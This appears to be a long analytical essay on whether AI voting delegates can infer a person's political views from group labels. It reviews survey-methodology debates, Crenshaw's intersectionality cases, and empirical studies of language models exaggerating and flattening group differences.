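All this evidence comes from surveys, and survey answers do not always reflect what people believe. If every liberal and conservative sided with their own camp on all ten of the beliefs that Liu and colleagues counted, but ticked the wrong box 5% of the time, about 40% of them would still appear to hold at least one belief of the other side. That is close to 44.5%, so we cannot tell from the 44.5% figure alone how many people have heterodox convictions.

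In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for doubting that survey answers always reflect real opinions. He used interviews in which the same people had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides between interviews, although the overall split hardly changed. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on these questions and answered almost at random. Political scientists now call such answers non-attitudes.

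If Converse is right, a delegate that ignores a conservative's unusual answer might serve her better than one that follows it. She may have misspoken or said something just to get through the interview, and her group's majority view might be closer to what she would think if she considered the matter. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions explained much of the instability in people's answers, because even a person with a settled view can answer differently each time if she is unsure what the question means.

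Fowler and his co-authors tried to separate random answers from considered ones by looking for patterns. One survey asked whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. A centrist would oppose both changes, while someone who supports both is probably not paying attention. With at least 20 questions, a statistical model can estimate which of three descriptions best fits a person's answers: a position on the left-right scale, the idiosyncratic group's shared pattern of answers, or random choice.

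By this method, 72.8% of respondents fitted the scale and only 6.5% seemed to answer at random. In a survey with 133 questions, under 1% seemed to do so. If that is right, most people who give mixed answers do have opinions, and many of them are centrists. They reject both a $15 minimum wage and abolishing the minimum wage, so a single moderate view can produce one conservative and one liberal answer in a survey.

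Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, accept that these voters matter but argue that the method finds far too many people who fit the scale. Their objection can be pictured on a map where each respondent is a dot, with economic views running one way and cultural views the other. The left-right scale is a line across the map. The idiosyncratic group is a single point, because the model gives everyone in it the same probability of answering yes to any given question. The coin-tossers are another point. The model matches each dot to the nearest of the three, and since a line covers more of the map than a point does, it matches most dots to the scale.

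The model can therefore detect only one kind of idiosyncratic voter at a time. If the point settles among people who are left-wing on economics and conservative on culture, it is far from people with the opposite mix of views. The model then tends to place that second group on the line, usually near its middle, and classify them as moderates.

David Broockman and Benjamin Lauderdale tested the method on simulated voters whose true views they knew. For 5,000 of these voters, views in each of 15 policy areas were unrelated to views in the others. The method should have classified them all as idiosyncratic, but it placed about three quarters of them on the left-right scale. In another test, they generated every respondent by one common process, keeping only the correlations between questions from the real surveys. The method placed about the same share of people on the scale as in the real data.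 The 72.8% therefore appears to reflect how answers correlate across the whole public more than how many people are ideological.

They also point to other studies, all of which find far less ideology in the public than Fowler's team does. One found that a single left-right dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in answers, and another found that only 20% to 40% of people hold stable ideological views. On a typical issue, only 18% of voters support a policy between the two parties' positions, which suggests that real centrists are uncommon. Broockman or Lauderdale co-wrote most of these studies, which do not all measure the same thing.

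None of this settles whether the unusual answers are convictions. For that, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions more than once. Broockman and Lauderdale write the answer of person *i* to question *j* at time *t* as

*y*ᵢⱼₜ = *β*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ) + *ν*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *x*ᵢ is the person's place on the left-right scale, *α*ⱼ is the place on the scale where the question divides people, and *β*ⱼ is how sharply it divides them. Together these give the answer that her ideology predicts. *ν*ᵢⱼ is her lasting departure from that prediction and *ε*ᵢⱼₜ is whatever changes from one interview to the next, so a single interview is not enough to tell the two apart.

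Suppose 20% of conservatives tell an interviewer they support abortion rights. If they all mean it, the same 20% will say so again a year later. If instead every conservative has a 20% chance of giving that answer each time, only 4% will give it both times.

In 2018, Lauderdale and two colleagues estimated that left-right ideology accounts for only about a quarter of the stable variation in people's opinions. The rest is also stable, so random answering does not explain it. Much of what looks like inconsistency in surveys therefore seems to consist of opinions that people keep, although a person can repeat an answer without caring much about it, and Converse was surely right that some answers mean nothing.

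If Fowler's team is right, a delegate could improve on the group label by asking a few well-chosen questions to place a user between left and right, then predicting most of her other views from that position. If Broockman and Lauderdale are right, this would fail for many people. Marta, for example, might be classed as a moderate and get moderate advice on the death penalty, although she wants to abolish it. The panel evidence favours Broockman and Lauderdale, so a delegate would probably have to ask about the issues themselves.

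### Combined groups

The idea of intersectional identity comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) argued that American courts and political movements treated race and sex as separate subjects and so overlooked Black women. Courts tended to base their idea of sex discrimination on white women's experience and their idea of race discrimination on Black men's, so a Black woman could expect protection only where her experience matched one or the other.

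Kimberlé Crenshaw's leading example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, in which Wangelin (1976), a federal judge in Missouri, ruled against five Black women. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers by seniority, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The women argued that the seniority system continued the effects of the earlier discrimination against them.

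The court allowed the Black women suing General Motors to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It found no past sex discrimination to perpetuate, because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. The court dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another race case against the company, but they said this would defeat the purpose of their suit. It also worried that recognising Black women as a class would open the way to endless combinations of protected groups.

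A company that hires white women and Black men can still shut out Black women, and its figures for all women and for all Black employees would not reveal it. Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from either road, or from both, can hit someone standing in the middle. She calls Black women's experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" because they may face the same treatment as white women, the same as Black men, both at once, or something that neither group faces.

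Her argument is about discrimination, but the same arithmetic applies to the opinions a voting adviser deals with. The earlier example of the town with 40 conservative Catholics showed that figures for two overlapping groups put almost no limits on what the people in both groups might think. A delegate cannot reliably fill that gap by adding the usual effect of being conservative to the usual effect of being Catholic, as the next table shows. In each of its two invented towns, the first four groups have 100 people each, and the figures are the share of each group that supports a ballot measure.

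| Group | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Catholics | 90% | 10% |
| Other conservatives | 10% | 90% |
| Other Catholics | 10% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 10% |
| All conservatives | 50% | 50% |
| All Catholics | 50% | 50% |

A delegate that knew only the last two rows could not tell the towns apart. Conservatives are evenly split in both towns, and so are Catholics, so the delegate would reasonably give a conservative Catholic a 50% chance of supporting the measure. In fact, 90% of conservative Catholics support it in Town A and 90% oppose it in Town B.

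Separate figures for the other three groups are not enough to work out support among conservative Catholics either. If the effects of the two labels added up, support among conservative Catholics would equal support among other conservatives, plus support among other Catholics, minus support among everyone else. In Town A that gives 10% + 10% − 90% = −70%, which is impossible. Being conservative lowers support there among non-Catholics but raises it among Catholics, so there is no single effect of being conservative to add.

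These numbers are extreme, and real groups may be much closer to the sum on most questions. Crenshaw's cases do not show how often political opinions combine this way. The only way to find out for a given question is to ask enough people who belong to both groups. Crenshaw describes a case in which the shortage of such people decided the outcome.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged that the company discriminated by race and sex in promotions. The court would not let her represent all the women there because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, not simply as a woman. She could therefore use only the figures for qualified Black women, not the figures for all women, which showed a significant gap between men and women. There were so few qualified Black women that promoting two of them to supervisor would have closed the gap for that group, and the court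 found no proof of discrimination.

Crenshaw objects both when courts treat Black women as no different from white women, as in the General Motors case, and when courts treat them as too different to represent other women, as in *Moore*. She acknowledges that these objections can look contradictory but argues that both can be right, because Black women share some experiences with other women and some with other Black people, and have others of their own. An AI delegate faces the same difficulty with conservative Catholics. They might think like other conservatives on taxes, like other Catholics on the death penalty, and like neither group on immigration, and the delegate cannot infer from the two labels which pattern holds on which measure.

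## How language models turn a label into a stereotype

With good survey figures for conservative Catholics, Marta's delegate could still misjudge her, but it would have data on how often people with her label disagree. Most delegates would instead rely on a language model's picture of the group, which can exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the variety within each group.

Suppose people rate their support for tax cuts from 1 to 7, and conservatives average 5 while liberals average 3. A model that puts the averages at 6 and 2 exaggerates the difference. A model that gets both averages right but has every conservative answer 5 flattens the group, because some real conservatives answer 2 and others answer 7.

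On yes-or-no questions, the two distortions tend to occur together. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a measure, a model that answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap and removes all disagreement within each group. Each answer is still the best single guess about a member, but the answers don't show that this guess is wrong for 40% of each group.

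### Distinctive traits and common traits

In 2016, the economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed that people build stereotypes from the traits that most distinguish a group, even when few members have them. They call a trait representative of a group when its share in the group, divided by its share in a comparison group, is high. Ahler and Sood later used the same ratio.

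Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, use red hair to illustrate how a stereotype forms. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. Red hair seems typical of the Irish because it is more than five times as common among them, even though nine in ten don't have it.

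Survey figures from Fowler's team show how this could mislead a delegate about conservatives. Support for a ban on late-term abortion is about 3 times as high in the conservative third of respondents as in the liberal third, while support for making abortion illegal is about 14 times as high. By this measure, making abortion illegal is much more representative of conservatives, even though most of the conservative third want the late-term ban and reject the wider ban.

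A second formula from Bordalo and his co-authors describes how far a stereotype exaggerates. If *A* is a group's real average on some scale and *B* is the comparison group's, people who stereotype the group believe its average to be

*A* + *γ*(*A* − *B*)

The belief is accurate when *γ* is zero and exaggerates a real difference when *γ* is positive. Psychologists therefore say that such stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth." In the tax example, a *γ* of 0.5 would move the believed conservative average from 5 to 6.

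Sullam Jeoung and her co-authors tested six models on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For each question, Republicans and Democrats had placed themselves on a scale, and respondents had also placed each party on it. The models placed only the parties. The average *γ* was 0.44 for the human respondents and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models, with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro the highest. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, the estimate for Republicans would be 4.9 with a *γ* of 0.44 and 6.2 with a *γ* of 1.66.

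The size of *γ* varied widely between questions, and for three of the six models its standard deviation was larger than its average. The models also exaggerated less on a questionnaire about moral values, where Llama 3 8B tended to understate the differences between groups. The ratio did not always explain the exaggeration either. On the election questions, its estimated effect on how the models portrayed Republicans had the wrong sign for Llama 2 and, very slightly, for GPT-4.

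People in the survey placed themselves, whereas the models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's platform may be further from the centre than its average supporter, so some of the apparent exaggeration could be correct. That would not explain why the models placed the parties further apart than people who answered the same question did, though those people may have been wrong. A delegate that uses the party's position as a stand-in for a supporter's commits the fallacy of division, even if it has the party's position right.

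### Predicting how real people voted

A more direct test is to give a model a few facts about a real person and ask it how she voted. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras did this in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) for 10,912 respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020 who had reported voting for one of the two main presidential candidates. Each profile gave the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not her party. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each had to answer with one candidate's name.

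The researchers then compared each group's predicted Democratic share with the share its members had reported. They summarised the comparison as gap amplification, the slope of a regression of predicted shares on reported ones:

*β* = Σ *N*ᵣ(*θ*ᵣ − *θ̄*)(*m*ᵣ − *m̄*) / Σ *N*ᵣ(*θ*ᵣ − *θ̄*)²

*N*ᵣ is the number of people in group *r*, *θ*ᵣ is the Democratic share they reported and *m*ᵣ is the share the model predicted. Bars over symbols mark averages weighted by group size. With only two groups, *β* is the predicted gap divided by the real one. A value of 1 means the model reproduces the real differences, and a value above 1 means it exaggerates them.

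In one version of the test, on the 2020 election, each profile contained only one attribute, such as gender. The researchers repeated each prompt 20 times, and Claude gave the same answer every time, so it assigned everyone in a group to the same candidate. Llama was less rigid, and declined to answer half of the prompts that gave only a gender. With full profiles, both models came much closer to reality, but neither matched it.

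| Gap amplification, 2020 | Claude, one attribute | Claude, full profile | Llama, one attribute | Llama, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.1 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 18.1 | 3.58 | 11.8 | 2.34 |
| Education | 4.8 | 1.34 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

The amplification of 18.1 for gender is high mostly because men and women differed so little, so it does not by itself show that Claude stereotypes gender far more than race. Claude assigned all women to Joe Biden and all men to Donald Trump, a gap of 100 points, so an amplification of 18.1 implies a real gap of about 5.5 points. Any model that assigned all women to one candidate and all men to the other would have received the same score.

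Claude's answer for men may not have matched how most men in the 2020 sample voted. Among the first 200 respondents, 58% had voted for Biden. If the rest were similar, a small majority of the men had voted for him too, and assigning all of them to Trump was wrong for most of them. The sample is unweighted, so men across the country may have voted differently. Still, a delegate that uses gender this way might recommend a candidate whom most of its male users reject.

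With full profiles, Claude still predicted a gender gap of about 20 points in 2020. Claude put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. The errors went in the same direction in 2012 and 2016. In all three elections, both models also put the Democratic share too low among people with at most a high school education, by 4.7 to 10.8 points for Claude and 6.3 to 16.2 for Llama. But Llama leaned Republican overall in the first two elections, which accounts for some of its error.

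Errors for racial groups were less consistent. In 2020, both models came within a point of the real Democratic share among Black voters, but overestimated it by about 14 points among Native Americans. The sample included only 89 Native Americans, so the second figure is imprecise. In 2016, Claude's estimates were not significantly off for any racial group.

The usual measures of accuracy would have shown almost none of this. Both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly in 2020. Claude's error for the whole sample never exceeded 3.1 points in the three elections, because its errors for different groups partly cancelled out.

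Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal that its prediction is wrong. Qi and colleagues ran each respondent's full profile five times. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. A user who repeated her question could take Claude's consistency as a sign of certainty, although about 15% of its predictions were wrong.

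The study measures how well the models reproduce each group's vote share, not how they treat people whose views differ from their group's. A model can get a share right and still misjudge many members, as a delegate that draws its answers at random does. The votes that Claude and Llama got wrong probably include many cast by people whose vote does not fit their ideology, but the researchers do not report results for those people separately.

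### Hiding a label or adding a warning

One apparent remedy is to withhold the label that causes the stereotype. When Qi and colleagues removed one attribute at a time from the full profiles for 2020, the results depended on which attribute they removed.

Removing gender from the profiles reduced the largest error for either gender by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Removing education reduced Claude's largest error for an education group by 64% but did not significantly change Llama's. None of these removals significantly reduced the share of individual votes that the models predicted correctly. Gender seems to add little information about a person's vote beyond the rest of the profile, so including it mainly introduces errors.

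Removing race had the opposite effect, raising the average error across racial groups by 42% for Claude and 41% for Llama. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters had been within a point of the real figure, but without race it was 18.5 points too low. Many Black voters who call themselves moderate or conservative vote Democratic, and a model given their ideology but not their race would tend to count them as Republicans. Claude's largest error for any racial group also rose, from 12.4 to 18.5 points, but that change was not statistically significant.

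To make a delegate fairer, a developer would therefore have to check whether each demographic label adds real information about how people vote or mainly leads the model to exaggerate group differences, rather than simply hide them all.

Telling a model to be fair can increase its errors. Qi and colleagues added an instruction to avoid "systematically under-representing the voting preferences" of the respondent's racial or ethnic community. With this instruction, Claude's error for Native Americans rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points for 2020, and its error for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders rose from 4 to 14 points for 2012. Its overall gap amplification for race rose from 1.10 to 1.27 for 2020.

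This is probably because the instruction's wording implies that members of a community share voting preferences, so a model that follows it gives the label more weight. The instruction did not have the same effect on Llama, whose errors for racial groups changed little or fell slightly. Asking Claude instead to consider individual facts and the community's preferences separately did less harm to its predictions but did not fix them.

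The researchers also altered Llama's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They added a pattern that distinguished profiles of white voters from those of other voters. This made the gender errors worse, and nearly every vote that changed moved towards the Democrat.

Warnings about stereotyping itself may work better. Jeoung and colleagues told models that people overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are, then asked the questions about the parties again. For GPT-4, the warning cut the stereotyping index on the election questions from about 115 to 27. Asking it to give reasons brought the index down to 33. But the warning raised the index for Llama 3 8B from 11 to 17 and hardly changed it for Qwen2.5. These models are older than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their task was to place parties on a scale, so we don't know whether the warning would have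 improved the vote predictions.

### Combinations of groups

Marta gave her delegate two labels, and models might make larger errors when they combine labels. Qi and colleagues checked this by splitting each racial group into men and women. With the split, Claude's largest error for any group rose from 5.1 to 13.9 points in 2012, from 7.1 to 17.5 in 2016 and from 13.5 to 14.3 in 2020.

But smaller groups give noisier figures, so the largest error would usually rise even if gender made no difference. To allow for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and recalculated the largest error each time. Only 1% of the shuffles produced an error as large as the real one for 2012, and only 2.5% did for 2016, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those years. Every shuffle did for 2020, so chance could explain that year's error. For Llama, chance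 was an unlikely explanation only in 2016.

Across elections, the models repeatedly underestimated the Democratic share by 15 to 22 points among Hispanic men and among Hispanic voters with at most a high school education. Some of these groups were fairly large, including one of 266 men. The models also underestimated the Democratic share among men and less educated voters in general, so the errors for these Hispanic groups may simply combine those general errors with errors about Hispanic voters. The results do not show that the models have a special stereotype of Hispanic men.

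Language models can also portray the same group differently when its label is combined with another. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) reports that language models portrayed women as slightly more similar to one another than men were. This difference was consistent among African and Hispanic Americans, but not among Asian and White Americans.

The broadest evidence on combined groups comes from models' ratings of people rather than their predictions of how people will vote. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared how 193 people and five open-source models rated 50 intersectional groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups,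 such as white heterosexual men, more positively.

The researchers measured the mismatch by calculating how far the models' ratings would have to move to match the human ones. On average, this distance was 1.5 to 2 times the distance between people's own ratings of different traits. The mismatch also varied between groups. Across disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, all five models fell below the four-fifths threshold Khan and colleagues used to judge whether a model is about equally faithful to different groups.

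A model could rate a group unfairly and still predict its members' votes well. But these results are a reason not to assume that a model that represents large groups accurately will also represent the smaller groups within them accurately.

### Less variety than real people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked people and models to answer questions in their own words, which allows more variety than a vote for one of two candidates. They recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. The nine questions included what it is like to be a woman in America today and what respondents think about immigration.

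GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity. The researchers collected 100 answers per identity from each source. They compared the wording and meaning of the answers and sorted each answer into one of five categories, for example by how conservative it was.

All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five categories. When models answered as non-binary people, they often described the same difficulty, which was that others ignored their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

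The researchers tried to restore variety to GPT-4's answers by raising its temperature, which makes its word choice more random. At a temperature of 1.4 (the default is 1.0), the model began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's by most measures. This randomness can change a model's wording without adding any knowledge of how members of a group disagree.

All these models date from 2023, but the narrowing persists. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that simulated answers were narrower than human ones in three datasets. It also distinguishes between predicting the average answer to a question, how common each answer is, and how a particular person departs from the average. A model can predict the average well and still be useless to Marta, who needs it to predict how she departs from that average. The study's simulated respondents could not predict specific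 people's answers.

### Why training produces these pictures

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the text that models learn from. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and text that contains a phrase such as "a Catholic" is often written about Catholics rather than by them. A Catholic who complains online about her water bill has no reason to mention her faith. The label therefore appears more often alongside whatever makes Catholics seem different, which would lead a model to exaggerate those differences.

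The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what the group's members had said. On the question about life in America, the models' portrayal of white people was closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons across models and measures. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people.

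In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Sighted people might imagine that blindness shapes a person's view of immigration this way. But the pattern was not universal. On the political questions, the portrayal of white people was closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive showed little effect.

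When the researchers asked for the views of someone with a name common among Black Americans, instead of the views of "a Black man", the answers were often closer to what Black participants had said. This supports the explanation, because names are more likely than group labels to appear next to a person's own words. Using names helped less for white Americans.

For flattening, Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn. In the main stage of training, a model adjusts its predictions to make the training text as probable as possible. They argue that this rewards the most likely answer, and so erases the minorities within a group. That explanation is incomplete. Suppose a share *p* of the relevant texts express a group's usual view, and the model gives that view a probability *q*. The average loss, which training tries to reduce, is

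*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The expected training loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If 75% of the texts express the usual view, the model does best by giving that view a probability of 75%, not 100%. Training of this kind should therefore preserve the variety in the text. But if the text is mostly by outsiders who describe a group as uniform, the model will learn that description.

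Later training may narrow the range further. After the main stage, developers usually tune a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. In a standard version of this method, the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the raters' approval. Suppose the usual view starts at 75%, and approval gives it a factor four times as large as the unusual view's. Its new probability is

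(0.75 × 4) / (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.92

The unusual view falls from 25% to 8%, although the group has not changed. This can happen even if raters are not prejudiced, since they might prefer answers that sound familiar or avoid controversy.

It is unclear how much tuning contributes in practice. Wang and colleagues suspect that tuning explains why the GPT models' answers varied especially little. But Wizard Vicuna's answers also varied less than people's, even though its developers had removed moralising examples from its tuning data, so tuning models to avoid offence cannot be the whole cause. Jeoung and colleagues list the effect of raters' preferences on stereotypes as a question for further research.

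### Larger models and contrary results

Better models might be expected to grow out of these errors, but a comparison of four models gives little sign of it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama on questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers a label explains:

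*η*² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figure was about 10% among people and 60% to 69% in the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inflated the importance of labels on the American survey more than the small Llama model did.

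Chen and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the differences between groups and do not reduce the variation within them. Their measure, *η*², can't distinguish the two because it is the share of total variation that the label explains, which rises in either case. If two groups of equal size have averages one point apart and standard deviations of 2, the label explains about 6% of the variation. That share rises to 50% if a model moves the averages four points apart and keeps the standard deviations at 2, or if it leaves the averages alone and cuts the standard deviations to 0.5.

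The gaps between the highest and lowest groups were two to four times as large in the models' answers as among people, which is separate evidence of exaggeration. But this doesn't rule out flattening, and the models may well do both.

The researchers also compared the models with a lookup table, built from real survey data, that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model roughly matched it, and a standard regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, models that had to give a single answer were right 14 to 22 percentage points less often than the table. A delegate that knows only a person's demographic labels would therefore do at least as well using survey results as asking any of these models.

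The models did better when Chen and colleagues asked them for the probability of each answer, and their overall shares of each answer then came close to the real ones, especially on the American survey. This approach worked better still in a Czech study, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), which gave four OpenAI models ten facts about each of 3,880 survey respondents. The models estimated how likely each person was to vote in the 2021 parliamentary election, and for which party. When the researchers added up the probabilities, the best models came within about 2.5 percentage points of the official party shares on average, roughly as close as a good pre-election poll.

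This is evidence against the view that models can only produce caricatures. The results also matched known patterns in Czech politics, such as which parties draw on similar voters. But one of the models, GPT-4.1, had already learned the outcome; when the researchers asked it for the result directly, its answer was off by only 0.5 points. Neruda and colleagues did not test whether the models predicted each person's vote correctly, and their method relies on individual errors cancelling out.

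Claude's errors in the American elections also partly cancelled out, so its totals were close even though its figures for men were about 10 points off. Asking for probabilities does not reliably fix that problem. On the American survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated the importance of group labels slightly more when it gave probabilities than when it gave single answers.

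## When a person's stated views conflict with the label

In most of these tests, the models knew which groups a person belonged to but not what she thought about particular issues. Marta could tell her delegate that she wants to abolish the death penalty. If the delegate then stops assuming she holds the usual conservative view, the stereotype can distort its advice only on subjects she has not mentioned. But if the label continues to shift the advice towards that view, telling the delegate once may not be enough.

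### How far a stated view should change the estimate

Once Marta says how she would vote on a measure, her delegate has no reason to look up what most conservatives think of it. Her label is still useful for measures she has not mentioned, but the delegate should adjust how much weight it gives the label based on her other opinions.

Suppose that 150 of 200 conservatives oppose repealing the death penalty and the other 50 support repeal. Suppose also that 20% of the opponents (30 people) and 50% of the supporters (25 people) want a path to citizenship. Marta has told her delegate only that she wants one too. Of the 55 conservatives who agree with her on citizenship, 30 oppose repeal, so the probability that she opposes it falls from 75% to about 55%.

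She then says she wants higher taxes on the rich. If 6 of the 30 opponents and 10 of the 25 supporters agree, the probability falls to 6 in 16, or 37.5%. The delegate should now recommend repeal, although she has never mentioned the death penalty.

Each new statement changes the odds by the same rule:

new odds = old odds × Pr(statement | opposes repeal) / Pr(statement | supports repeal)

Here the odds start at 3 to 1, and the two statements lower them to 3 × (0.2/0.5) × (0.2/0.4) = 0.6, or 3 to 5.

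A delegate can therefore fail Marta even after she has stated an opinion. It might contradict that opinion, or follow it but ignore what it implies about her other views.

### Models that returned to the stereotype

Liu and colleagues tested whether models contradict a stated opinion. They gave seven models released in 2023 a description of a person's group and one of their opinions, and asked for statements that the person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported that opinion or its opposite. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

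One of the opinions was support for a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. The researchers paired it with a liberal, whom it fits, and with a conservative, whom it does not. The second pairing is an incongruous profile and matches one of Marta's conflicts. They also tested each opinion without a group. The table shows the share of statements that supported the opinion in the description, averaged over the seven models.

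| Topic | No group given | Group fits the opinion | Group clashes with the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Adding a group that matched the opinion made almost no difference, but adding one that clashed with it lowered the score on political topics by almost 16 points, so about a quarter of the statements supported the opposite of the opinion the model had just read. Judging by this test, Marta would have done better to leave out the word "conservative".

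The effect of a group label that clashed with the stated opinion varied between models. On political topics, it lowered GPT-3.5's score from 100% to 83.5% and the smallest Tulu 2 model's from 86.2% to 63.8%. On race and gender, GPT-3.5 followed the stated opinion almost regardless of the group. But its statements were much more alike than those of the other models, which suggests that it followed the opinion partly by repeating it.

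Developers have replaced all these models several times, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a current delegate would make this mistake. The models also wrote in a person's voice, which differs from recommending a vote to her. But the task was easier than Marta's case in one way, because the description stated the opinion the model had to express and the model didn't have to infer it.

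What a user says later in a conversation can also weaken the effect of what they said at the start. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations in which a user first stated their age group, gender, race or social class, then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a different group. For example, a man might ask about designing clothes.

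The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the user's group from the model's internal activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations, even though users had stated their gender. Google's Gemma 2 9B did worse for some groups. For instance, when white users asked about things associated with another race, the probe detected that race more often than the one they had stated.

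The models' answers showed less of this. When the user asked directly what her race or gender was, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. But when she asked for something that depended on her background, such as a story about herself, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of answers. A user who checked what the model had recorded about her might therefore find nothing wrong and still get advice meant for someone else.

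The researchers could largely correct the model's internal picture of the user by adding the pattern for her stated group to the model's activations. This method requires the user to have stated a group. When she had not, they tried to push the model towards having no information about her, but its answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Vera Neplenbroek and her co-authors found that a fact users state about themselves can lose influence as a conversation goes on. However, they tested groups and hobbies rather than political opinions, and their users were stating a label, whereas Marta would be correcting one. Their results therefore don't show that a stated view on the death penalty would lose influence in the same way.

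### Conflicting cues

Marta's two labels conflict on the death penalty even before she has given an opinion. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, looked at how models handle such conflicts. They asked three models to predict how 100 people from the World Values Survey answered 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. In one version, the model first wrote down what each of a person's traits suggested about the question, then used those notes to choose an answer.

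One man, born in the 1970s with a medium level of education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model's output listed his sex as evidence for agreement and his education as evidence for disagreement. The model then predicted that he would disagree, with reasoning that covered only equal access to education.

Ziyun Yu and her co-authors interpret this as a failure to reason about conflicting evidence. The example only weakly supports that interpretation, because both notes were guesses from his labels and many men like him would have disagreed. The overall results are more informative. The models predicted the exact answer to questions about gender and politics only 29% to 42% of the time, and writing the notes first did not reliably help.

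For half of the questions, the notes expressed the same view whichever trait the model considered. For example, they always supported allowing a government to keep people under video surveillance in public places. In such cases, the model seems to replace the person's opinion with its own default opinion rather than a stereotype of her group. The researchers attribute this to tuning on human ratings, but they did not test untuned models, so this remains a guess. The result would be much the same for Marta, though she could not avoid it by withholding her label.

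Politicians with divided loyalties are another test, and their votes are public. Members of the European Parliament belong to a national party and usually also to a European group, and the two may disagree. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models predict how 710 members voted on 47 proposals in 2024. They gave the models anonymised speeches from the debate and a profile of each member.

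The best model scored 0.793 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of its yes, no and abstention predictions. Always predicting the majority vote would have scored 0.666. A smaller model scored 0.681 with the member's name alone, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full profile, so the party label accounted for most of the full profile's gain over the name alone.

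That label worked well because members usually vote with their party. The smaller model's predicted votes were only slightly more uniform within parties than the real ones. The best model predicted the majority position of the centre-left and progressive groups correctly in most cases. Maximilian Kreutner and his co-authors infer that most of its mistakes about these groups involved heterodox members, those who voted differently from their group.

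The best model almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6% of the real votes were abstentions. Kreutner and his co-authors suggest that a member may abstain when her party and her European group disagree, because voting with either could damage her career. A model that overlooks abstention wrongly represents such a member as either loyal or rebellious.

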